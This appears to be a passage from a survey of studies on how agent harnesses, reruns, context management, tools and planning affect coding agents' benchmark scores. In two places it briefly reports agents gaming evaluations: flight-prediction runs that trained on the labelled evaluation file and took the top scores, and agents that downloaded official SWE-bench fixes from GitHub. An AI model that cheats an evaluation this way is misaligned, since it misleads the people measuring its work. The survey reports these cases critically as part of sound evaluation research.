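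The leaderboard's logs suggest a cause for gpt-oss. The model called a file-editing tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, but the harness had no such tool. To find out which other tools it expected, Mavrin gave it prompts without any tool definitions and recorded what it tried to call. In text, the model named more than 170 tools for browsing a project, but it actually called only a few: a command line, `apply_patch`, and tools for listing folders, searching and opening files. Defining the folder-listing tool in the system message (the instructions at the start of a run) raised its use on suitable prompts from 29% to 99%.

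The other problem was the message format. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called Harmony, which keeps reasoning, tool calls and the final answer in separate channels. Most server software converts Harmony to a more common format, and the conversion can distort the model's output. Mavrin built a harness on top of mini-SWE-agent that uses Harmony throughout, offers the expected tools and lets the model retry after a malformed call. In this harness, gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium, close to the 60.7% and 53.2% that OpenAI had published.

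Mavrin concludes that a mismatched harness would be expected to produce the 36-point gap for gpt-oss-120b. The evidence supports this only in part. Mavrin tested the 20b model, while the 26% score is for the 120b model, and the paper has no run of gpt-oss-20b in plain mini-SWE-agent. The new harness changed the tools and the format together, so the effect of each is unknown. At high effort, Mavrin also restarted attempts that overflowed the context window until they finished, which gave some tasks more than one try. Still, the results match OpenAI's figures at two effort levels, which is hard to explain by luck. The match also means that, seven months after the model's release, a public harness had equaled the developer's own results but not exceeded them.

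Mavrin gives the two scores for Devstral Small 2 but doesn't analyze the logs. *Pairing Matters* covers an earlier Devstral Small, which Mistral developed with the maintainers of OpenHands. The model solved 54 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in mini-SWE-agent. Half of its failures in mini-SWE-agent were runs that went in circles or used up their budget, compared with 7% in OpenHands. This fits the idea that training a model for one harness makes it weaker in others, but it doesn't establish what happened with Devstral Small 2.

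Missing tools explain only a small part of the 39-point gap for Qwen3.8-27B in Harness-Bench. Goose offers a command line and an image reader, but no tool for reading text files. In 261 Goose runs, Qwen called nonexistent tools 69 times, almost always to read a file, while the other models used the command line instead. These calls occurred on only 33 tasks, which would account for about 8 points of the gap even if Qwen had scored zero on all of them in Goose and its usual 65 in OpenCode. In other Goose runs, Yao and colleagues found that Qwen made the key decisions correctly but then kept going over the details without writing a plan or producing the files. Its Goose runs averaged 8 model calls per task, about half as many as in OpenCode.

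In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nanobot's context management replaced a tool's output with a notice before the model had seen the output.

Outright breakdowns of this kind were less common in *Pairing Matters*. Zhao and her co-authors used Claude models to sort 1,100 failed runs by cause, and attributed 7.5% to a failed exchange between model and harness or a fault in the environment. Another 35% stalled or ran out of budget, and 33% ended with a wrong or incomplete fix. These shares are rough, because the Claude models initially agreed on only 71% of the runs.

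In SWE-agent, 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures were stalled runs. The model used 87.8 million tokens per solved task there, compared with 9.5 million in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-agent's limits may have contributed to the low score, because the researchers adjusted some limits during the evaluation to stop long runs, and these were not equivalent across harnesses. The model's developer reported scores of 70.6% to 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses. Those runs covered a different set of tasks, but they suggest that much of the 44-point gap is not inherent to the model.

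### Gaps of 0 to 8 points

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences between Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. They drew 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to Terminal-Bench, and ran each pairing of model and harness once, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, passed 38% of the tasks in Goose and 46% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which may or may not be open-weight, passed 48% in Goose and 50% in the other two.

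The 8-point gap amounts to four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study is too small to rule out a large difference. Another table in the same paper gives different solved-task counts, which would make the gap for MiniMax 10 points. Liu and Han found even less variation on a newer edition of Terminal-Bench. With one run per harness on 50 tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 19 in mini-SWE-agent and 20 each in OpenCode and Claude Code.

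Vats and Golev's main finding is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.1 to 1.5 million against 28,000 to 37,000). They attribute the gap to the amount of text in each call, since both harnesses took a similar number of turns, but say that differences in how harnesses count tokens are also a likely factor.

Differences in how tokens are counted probably explain most of the gap. Goose's figure for Qwen 3.6 Plus works out to about 13,000 tokens per task, or 700 to 800 for each of its 18 turns. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's preamble alone, so Goose's total almost certainly leaves out most of the repeated input. In Harness-Bench, where the totals include repeated input, OpenCode used 0.8 to 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose, depending on which of the seven models in the table above was used.

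### What separates large gaps from small ones

| Study | Harnesses | Tasks | Runs | Gap, all harnesses (points) | Gap without the two weakest harnesses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 | 100 | 1 | 28 to 44 | 9 to 41 |
| Yao and colleagues | 7 | 274 | 1 | 5 to 39 | 1 to 10 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 | 350 | 3 | 10 to 24 | 4 to 10 |
| Vats and Golev | 3 | 50 | 1 | 2 to 8 | |
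| Liu and Han | 3 | 50 | 1 | 2 | |

The ranges cover the models in each study, without the closed GPT-5.6 models, and "weakest" means lowest on average.

Testing more harnesses tends to widen the gap between the best and worst scores. If harness scores were random draws from a single bell curve, the expected gap would be about 1.6 times as large with seven harnesses as with three. Larger sets are also more likely to include a harness that fits a model badly. Dropping the two weakest harnesses removes most of the difference between the large and small studies, except in *Pairing Matters*, though dropping them after seeing the results would shrink any range.

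The gap between harnesses also depends on the model, as a comparison of the same two harnesses shows. Vats and Golev's study and Harness-Bench both include Goose and OpenCode. OpenCode led by 2 and 8 points in Vats and Golev's study. In Harness-Bench, the two were within 3 points of each other for five of the seven models, but OpenCode led by 6.6 points with Gemma-4-31B and by 39.2 with Qwen3.8-27B. Yao and colleagues served only those two models themselves, so the server settings may have contributed.

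The effect of standardising prompts is harder to judge. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and the same written instructions for building, debugging and testing. This probably narrowed the gaps, because harnesses differ partly in their prompts. Zheng and colleagues standardised only the task prompt and left each harness's own instructions in place.

The gap between harnesses seems to depend less on the task set than on the pairing of model and harness, since both the largest and smallest gaps occur on SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite independent monitoring in which changing only the harness moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. In its developer's own tests, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score on the same benchmark varied by less than a point across harnesses.

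These studies suggest that switching a capable open model from one well-connected, widely used harness to another usually changes its score by less than 10 points. The gain available to a user is smaller still, because the best harness in a table is known only after the scores are in. To test this, Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model using one part of their tasks and scored the choice on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left the mean score practically unchanged.

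## How much of a harness difference is run-to-run variation?

An agent rarely gets the same score twice on the same tasks, even with the same weights and harness. Most of the comparisons so far ran each pairing of model and harness once, so chance produced some of the gaps they found. Repeating a run with nothing changed shows how large that share could be.

### Ten runs of the same agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Mistral's Devstral 2. They tested each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks each token. They ran each of the twelve setups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

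Depending on the setup, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Lowering the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. A model at temperature 0 always picks the token it rates most likely, so in theory two runs should be identical, but rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which of two closely rated tokens comes out ahead. In one Django task at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B shared their first 93 tokens and then phrased the next step slightly differently. In one run, the model searched only the file it assumed was right, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the syntax. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Everything a model writes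 becomes input for what it writes next, so a small early difference can grow into a different solution.

A harness's overall score varies much less between runs than the set of tasks it solves, because gains on some tasks mostly cancel losses on others. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on 300 tasks, its score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Retrying similarly helped open models. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run and 52.9% at least once in five runs. For Devstral 2 in nano-agent, the corresponding figures were 63.5% and 76.2%. Both increases are far larger than the 4.2-point gain that the SE-Agent team measured for DeepSeek-V3-0324.

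Run-to-run variation cannot explain every gap between harnesses. Devstral 2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, and no run in one came within 20 points of any run in the other. R2E-Gym allowed only 100 tool calls per task, compared with 500 in nano-agent, which may account for part of the difference. Qwen3-32B scored 7.5 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent.

For smaller gaps, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of each harness a researcher needs:

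n ≥ 2·((z₁ + z₂)·σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the true gap and σ is the standard deviation between runs. z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With σ at 1.5 points, a 1-point gap takes 36 runs of each harness, a 2-point gap takes 9, and a 10-point gap takes one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an evaluation guide, cautions that this spread is specific to the tasks, models and conditions tested, and that researchers should measure their own.

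### Comparing two runs task by task

When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task is more precise than comparing their overall scores. Only the tasks that one harness passes and the other fails help show which is better. If the harnesses are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that passes such a task.

Suppose one run with harness A and one with harness B give different results on 6 of 45 tasks, and A succeeds on all 6. If the harnesses were equally good, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. B winning all 6 would be equally unlikely, so McNemar's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.03. The gap is 13 points, but the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If A won five of the six, the gap would be 9 points and the p-value 0.22. With only five disagreements, the p-value would be 0.06 even if A won all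 of them.

The same reasoning gives the smallest gap a benchmark can detect. If two harnesses are equally good, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √(F/N), where F is the flip rate (the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two runs) and N is the number of tasks. A true gap has to be about 2.8 times that standard deviation to be detected four times in five. At a flip rate of 14% on 445 tasks, the standard deviation is 1.8 points and the detectable gap is about 5 points. Liu and Han get 5.2 points from an exact calculation.

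With 45 tasks and that flip rate, the chance of detecting a gap is below 80%, however large the gap is. The two runs must disagree on at least six tasks for the test to give a significant result, even if every disagreement favours the same harness, and they do so only 62% of the time. A gap of 13 points is detected about half the time.

### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han used reruns to check whether swapping the harness changes results more than running the same harness again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one of the three. Their main tasks were two sets from SWE-bench Verified. One has the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and the other has 447 of the remaining tasks, 445 of which could be scored. The agents had no internet access.

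All seven models except Claude Opus 5.5 have open weights. The two Qwen models ran on the team's own machines, and eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* covers the newer one's licence. The other four open-weight models ran through their vendors' APIs. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* and NVIDIA (2026) report MIT licences for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* announces the weights of HY4-Preview. TechNode reports that the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, which is also in Harness-Bench, are on Hugging Face.

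The table gives the number of hard tasks that each open model passed, out of 45 unless stated, with reruns after the comma:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
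| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |

No harness leads consistently. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks (11 points) in the first run, but in the second run each of the three harnesses passed 24 tasks. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses score within 1.5 points of one another.

At the median, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome on 13% of the hard tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Claude's runs agreed with one another more closely than the open models' runs did. With Claude's runs excluded, a rerun changed 16% of outcomes and a harness swap changed 13%, so for the open models, switching harnesses changed no more outcomes than rerunning in the same one.

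Liu and Han found no sign that a harness reliably wins on particular tasks. In 12 cases with the two Qwen models, two harnesses got different results on a hard task in both the first and second runs. The same harness won both times in 5 of these cases, and the winner changed in the other 7. The agents also edited much the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun.

The larger task set allows tighter estimates. These are the differences in pass rate for the three open models that ran on it, in points, with 90% intervals in brackets:

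| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |

In five of these nine comparisons, the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. The same is true of all three comparisons with Claude Opus 5.5, which makes eight of twelve. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model.

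Even with 445 tasks, a difference between harnesses can be statistically significant in one run but not over two. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which was significant even after correction for the three comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

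The same model also ran twice in each harness on two other benchmarks. On 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, the intervals rule out a gap of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Why OpenCode trailed with one model and led with another

Rerun variation alone can't explain OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. Judging by the logs, one cause may be OpenCode's cap of 32,000 tokens per response. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reasons past that cap, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't prompt it to continue after cutting it off. On the larger task set, 34 OpenCode attempts ended this way. All but one failed, and 32 of them left the project's files unchanged. Claude Code's cap cut off responses in 52 attempts, but only one of those attempts ended there. In mini-SWE-agent, no response was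 longer than 13,000 tokens.

The cap probably accounts for about half of the deficit. When Liu and Han left out every task on which either harness hit a limit or lost an attempt to a fault, OpenCode's gap to Claude Code shrank from 7.9 points to 3.4, and its gap to mini-SWE-agent from 9.2 to 4.6. They also raised the cap to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, with two runs at each setting. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

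In another test, they gave OpenCode the message that Claude Code uses to make the model continue, and reran 41 tasks that had failed because the response was cut off or the project was left untouched. OpenCode passed 63% with the message and 59% without it, so the unmodified harness solved more than half of the tasks it had failed the first time. The deficit on the larger set comes from one OpenCode run, so some of it may be bad luck. But OpenCode also trailed Claude Code by 9 points over two runs on the hard tasks.

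With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, averaged over two runs (90% interval 7 to 23 points). It led by only 1.8 points on the other 445 tasks and by 3 points on both sets combined. Liu and Han offer no mechanism for the 14-point lead, and it is the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, so chance has probably inflated it. But OpenCode's standing against the other two harnesses varied more from model to model than chance would easily explain (p = 0.01 and 0.02, before correction for multiple tests).

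### What the harness does to cost

With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the harnesses differed more clearly in cost than in pass rate. An attempt in Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as one in OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Over both runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the most expensive harness cost only 3% more than the cheapest.

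Token use depends on the size of the preamble, how much history the harness resends, and how many steps the model takes. GLM-5.3-Flash took a similar number of steps in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but Claude Code sent about 75,000 tokens per step and mini-SWE-agent about 46,000. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses despite its tiny preamble, because the model took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the history grew with each step.

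A tight budget can turn these differences into score differences. Liu and Han rescored the run in which the three harnesses had finished within 0.2 points of one another, counting any attempt with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code then scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

Benchmarks average over hundreds of tasks, which hides how much results on a single task can vary between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents one task, to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each resulting program on a million flights that the agents never saw, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

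One study ran three harnesses, Pi, OpenCode and Hermes, with two open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 52 times for each pairing. The six average scores spanned 0.0095, less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of a typical pairing. In a comparison of two harnesses on the same model with three runs each, the weaker harness would score higher 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the widest gap between harnesses on one model would take about 113 runs of each harness with GLM-5.3-Flash, and 39 with the larger GLM-5.3, which the study also ran with the same harnesses.

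These numbers are much higher than the 9 runs needed for a 2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified, because each score there averages over 500 tasks, which removes much of the noise. They come from one machine-learning task on hosted models, whose servers may have changed between runs.

Runs that break the task's data rules can also distort a ranking. Ten of the 312 runs either trained on the labelled evaluation file or computed features from the batch of flights they were predicting, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Five of the ten were Hermes runs with GLM-5.3-Flash. Hermes had the best average of the three harnesses on that model with those runs included, but OpenCode had the best average without them.

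### Which published gains are too small for one run?

At a flip rate of 14%, comparing two harnesses with one run each can reliably detect a gap of roughly 11 points on 100 tasks, 6 on 300 and 5 on 500. The gap must be larger for models whose scores vary more between runs. With the standard deviation of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, it must be about 6 points on 500 tasks.

SE-Agent's gains of 17 to 23 points on 500 tasks are far larger than typical run-to-run variation. The gaps of 28 to 44 points that Zhao and her co-authors found on 100 tasks are too, since the best and worst of six runs of one harness would typically differ by about 7 points. Claw-SWE-Bench averages three runs, which also makes it safe to attribute its 10-point gaps to the harness.

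SWE-Search's gains of 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 4.7 for DeepSeek-V2.5 are too small to distinguish from noise with one run on 300 tasks, and the 6.7-point gain for Qwen2.5-72B barely clears the threshold. But the score rose with all five models, by 5 points on average, which is much stronger evidence that search helps than any single gain. In SWE-agent's 2024 tests, removing the edit command lowered the score by 7.7 points, which clears the threshold, while the changes of 1.7 to 3.7 points could all be noise.

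Vats and Golev's 8-point gap on 50 tasks is also too small to distinguish from run-to-run variation using single runs. Liu and Han cite Zhipu AI's claim that its own harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code on the same model. Checking that claim would take about seven runs of each harness on a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified.

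## Which parts of a harness raise the score?

Swapping one harness for another changes the prompts, tools and handling of long histories at once, so you can't tell from the result which part made the difference. Three studies from August and September 2026 change only one part or a small package of parts. Together they cover context management, tools and planning, the main differences between minimal and product harnesses.

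For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the broadest of these studies, Fan, Zhang and colleagues wrote a harness whose parts they could switch on and off. They ran four models on their own machines: Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B and three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion weights. Each model attempted SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks), with up to 300 steps per task.

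The team tested 22 settings on each of eight model-benchmark combinations, for 176 runs in all. Twenty of the settings paired five ways of handling context with four window sizes, one removed planning, and one removed file tools. The team ran each setting only once per combination, so gaps below about 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11 points on Terminal-Bench could easily be due to chance.

### Context management

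Most of an agent's history is tool output, such as file listings and test logs. In a preliminary test in *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. Harnesses that have to save space therefore usually cut tool output first.

The most complete policy that Fan and colleagues tested works in two stages, with a soft limit at 60% of the usable window and a hard limit at 85%. In a 32,000-token window, those limits are at most about 19,000 and 27,000 tokens. The harness keeps the instructions, the task description and the most recent turns word for word, and can shorten only the middle of the history.

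When the history passes the soft limit, the harness replaces each long tool output in the middle of the history with a one-line note. The note gives the size of the missing output and the model's two options, which are to run the command again or to retrieve the original that the harness saved. The harness makes these replacements without calling the model.

If the history still exceeds the hard limit, the harness sends the oldest turns in the middle of the history to the same model in a separate call, with a prompt to summarize them under fixed headings, including the goal, the files touched, the errors encountered and the next step. The summary replaces those turns, and the model updates it the next time the history grows too long.

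The other policies use only some of these steps, except for one that does nothing. Under that policy, an attempt ends when its history no longer fits. Averaged over the four models, the policies that manage context beat doing nothing by 35.7 points on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token window. The gain fell to 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench it fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

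The gain from context management comes almost entirely from preventing overflow. Without management, 78.7% of the SWE-bench attempts overflowed the smallest context window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. With management, none did. In the smallest window, half of the unmanaged attempts ended within 20 to 30 turns, depending on the model, and most ended while the agent was still looking for the code to change. Managed attempts lasted much longer, but the agents divided their time between searching, editing and testing in much the same way.

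This table gives the scores on SWE-bench Verified without management and with the two-stage policy:

| Model | 32k window, none | 32k window, two-stage | 128k window, none | 128k window, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 42.2% | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 12.6% | 63.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

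In the small window, the 30B model gains the least because it fails most tasks even when the window is large. The 550B model still gains 6 points in the largest window, probably because it took the most turns per attempt of the four models, about 70.

Cutting old outputs, summarising, and doing both scored within a few points of one another in most settings. Doing both had the lowest average cost at every window size, because cutting early often made a summary unnecessary. Letting the model retrieve saved outputs did not measurably raise the score. In 32 comparisons, cutting with retrieval scored higher than cutting alone 15 times and lower 14 times. In more than half of the settings that offered retrieval, the model never used it.

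*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports the same pattern for a package of simpler rules. Once the prompt fills half of the context window, the harness, Yuj, starts to shorten old tool results. It keeps the newest four whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubles. In one Django task, an output of 26,684 characters shrank to 512. The package also includes a detector that steps in when the model repeats a failing command or keeps reading without editing, and a few safeguards against badly formed commands.

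Lewis compared this package with the same harness without it. Without the package, the harness resends the full history and stops when the context window is full. This baseline is a fair stand-in for a minimal harness because, with GPT-5.5, a closed model, its results matched mini-SWE-agent's on 87.6% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, about what one would expect from a rerun.

The main tests used 169 of those tasks, a limit of 480 seconds per attempt and four-bit versions of the weights:

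| Model | Window (tokens) | Solved without the package | Solved with the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| Devstral 2 | 20,480 | 22 | 53 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 20,480 | 16 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20,480 | 32 | 54 |

Lewis set the rules on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and did not adjust them for the other three models, so the gain does not depend on tuning the package to each model. Nemotron-Cascade 2's gain of nine tasks is too small to be certain (p = 0.06). The package recovered about half of the tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost with the smallest window.

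The same thing happened on SWE-bench Pro, where the package raised the number of solved tasks from 31 to 72 out of 316 in a 49,152-token window but made almost no difference in the widest window (101 without it, 99 with it). Lewis selected these 316 tasks because they had needed a lot of reading in an earlier run, so the gain on a random sample would probably be smaller.

FeatureBench, which asks agents to build new features, is a partial exception. In the widest window, the agents fully solved only 5 of its 183 tasks with or without the package, but the average share of target tests passed was 30.7% with it and 23.9% without it. This is weak evidence of a gain without context pressure, because the comparison ran an older version of the package against a newer, corrected version of the plain harness.

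Lewis tested the package only as a whole. The records suggest that the detector mattered least, since it intervened in only 31 of the 169 runs with the smallest window, while shortening occurred in 140 and the command safeguards took effect in 117. Runs with the package also made about twice as many model calls and used about twice as many prompt tokens, mainly because they continued after the plain runs had filled the window.

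Upgrading a harness that already manages its history, as SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode do, does not produce these large gains. mini-SWE-agent does not manage its history, yet it kept up with Claude Code and OpenCode in most of Liu and Han's runs, where the Qwen models had a window of 131,000 tokens. This is consistent with the small gain at 128,000 tokens. The large gains matter mostly to people whose hardware has too little memory to run a model with a long window.

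When the context window is large enough, context management mainly saves money. Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, first with its full history and then with a placeholder in place of every tool output older than ten turns. With placeholders, Qwen3-Coder 480B, which had a 256,000-token window, solved 54.8% of tasks instead of 53.4%, and the average cost per task fell from $1.29 to $0.61. Qwen3-32B solved 15.0% instead of 17.0%, at about half the cost. Model-written summaries did about as well as placeholders for both Qwen models. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), a rule-based method matches or exceeds the full history at lower cost.

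### Tools

The separate file tools in a product harness are typed, meaning each takes a fixed set of arguments. To change a file with Fan and colleagues' edit tool, the model supplies the path, the exact old text and the new text. The harness rejects the edit if the model has not read the file, if the old text is not in the file, or if the old text appears more than once and the model has not asked to replace every copy. Otherwise, it makes the change, returns a list of the changed lines and, for Python files, quickly checks for errors such as undefined names.

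The full set also has a command line and tools for reading, writing, listing and searching files and for fetching web pages. The shell-only setting keeps only the command line, the planning tool and the retrieval tool. It also removes the automatic error check and changes the instructions, so the comparison measures the combined effect of these interface changes.

The next table shows how many points file tools and planning each added to the score in Fan and colleagues' tests. Both comparisons used the 128,000-token window and two-stage context management.

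| Model | File tools, SWE-bench Verified | File tools, Terminal-Bench | Planning, SWE-bench Verified | Planning, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +15.0 | +10.1 | +11.6 | +4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | +1.6 | +4.5 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | −3.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | +23.2 | −6.7 | −0.4 | −2.2 |

The 30B model needed the file tools because it kept calling them even after they were removed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only attempts ended after calls to tools that did not exist, and the average attempt shrank from 71 turns to 15. Mavrin found that gpt-oss similarly kept calling a patch tool that mini-SWE-agent lacks. The 15-point gain therefore reflects the habits the model learned in training at least as much as the quality of the tools. A harness that answered such calls with a working shell command might get part of the gain.

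Mistral's 23-point gain has a similar source. With only a shell, it ended 32.8% of its SWE-bench attempts without editing a file, versus 1.2% with the full tool set. On Terminal-Bench, it used the shell for 72% of its actions even when it had the other tools, and scored 6.7 points higher without them. That difference is six tasks, so it may be chance.

The 550B model solved 18 more tasks on SWE-bench Verified with a shell alone than with the file tools, and cost 53% less. A shell command can combine several operations, such as searching a folder and printing the matching lines. With the shell alone, the model made about a third fewer calls, and its largest edit to a task's code was typically 54 lines, compared with 18 with the file tools. The 3.6-point gap is statistically significant in Fan and colleagues' test, but it is too small for one run of each setting to detect reliably.

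Web access complicates these results. Fan and colleagues left out a web search tool because a search could turn up the official fix, but they kept the tool that fetches pages. If the agents could download the fix from GitHub, as most did in Liu and Han's early runs, some scores are too high. However, the shell may have offered the same route, so neither setting necessarily had an advantage.

Tests outside this harness also suggest that models that use the shell well gain little from extra tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares five tool interfaces on two benchmarks of office work. Agents with a shell scored higher than agents without one, and adding typed tools to the shell did not detectably raise scores. An edit tool can still save tokens, since without one the model must write a script for each change. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), Claude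 could make changes only through Python scripts, and on SWE-bench its output grew with the amount of editing.

The best tool set therefore differs from model to model, and some harnesses already choose tools by model family. The harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) has fifteen tools but typically gives a model only a shell and an editor. Claude and Qwen models get an editor that replaces one string with another, while GPT models get the patch tool that OpenAI's models tend to use.

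### Planning

A planning tool is a to-do list that the harness stores for the model. In Fan and colleagues' version, the instructions tell the model to start by writing a list if a task has more than about three steps. Each item has a status (pending, in progress or completed), and only one can be in progress. The harness shows the current list to the model before every turn, but doesn't add old copies to the history. The model changes the list by sending a complete new one.

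Planning raised the 30B model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 11.6 points, from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without planning, half of the model's attempts ended within five turns and 68.6% ended without an edit, while with it the typical attempt lasted 40 turns and 27.8% ended without an edit. Planning seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model working, so other ways of preventing an early stop might work equally well. Claude Code, unlike OpenCode, sends a message after a cut-off response to address a related failure.

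Planning slightly lowered the two strongest models' scores on both benchmarks, by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. On SWE-bench Verified, it also cut the cost per task by about 30% for the 550B model and 32% for Mistral, mostly because the agents did less repeated testing after making their edit. The 120B model scored 2.6 points lower with planning on SWE-bench Verified and the same on Terminal-Bench.

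Fan and colleagues tested planning and file tools only with the largest context window and two-stage context management. The effects could differ in a small window, where the plan uses some of the limited space but might also preserve information the harness has cut.

### Adding parts to a minimal harness

*Beyond the Model* describes NanoHarness, a harness built by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent. The paper tests it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has open weights, and Qwen3.7-Max, which may not. The scores below are the average share of hidden tests passed.

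NanoHarness has file tools, a to-do list and context compression, much like Fan and colleagues' harness, but adds skills and subagents. Skills are written guides on subjects such as fixing build errors. The prompt contains only a short catalogue of them, and the model loads individual guides as needed. A subagent is a second run of the model that starts with an empty history and a restricted set of tools, carries out one assignment and returns a report to the main agent.

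The researchers wrote two sets of subagents. The general ones follow the stages of software development, such as requirements analysis, design and testing. The task-specific ones analyse the original program's behaviour, compare it with the agent's version, and review the work before submission.

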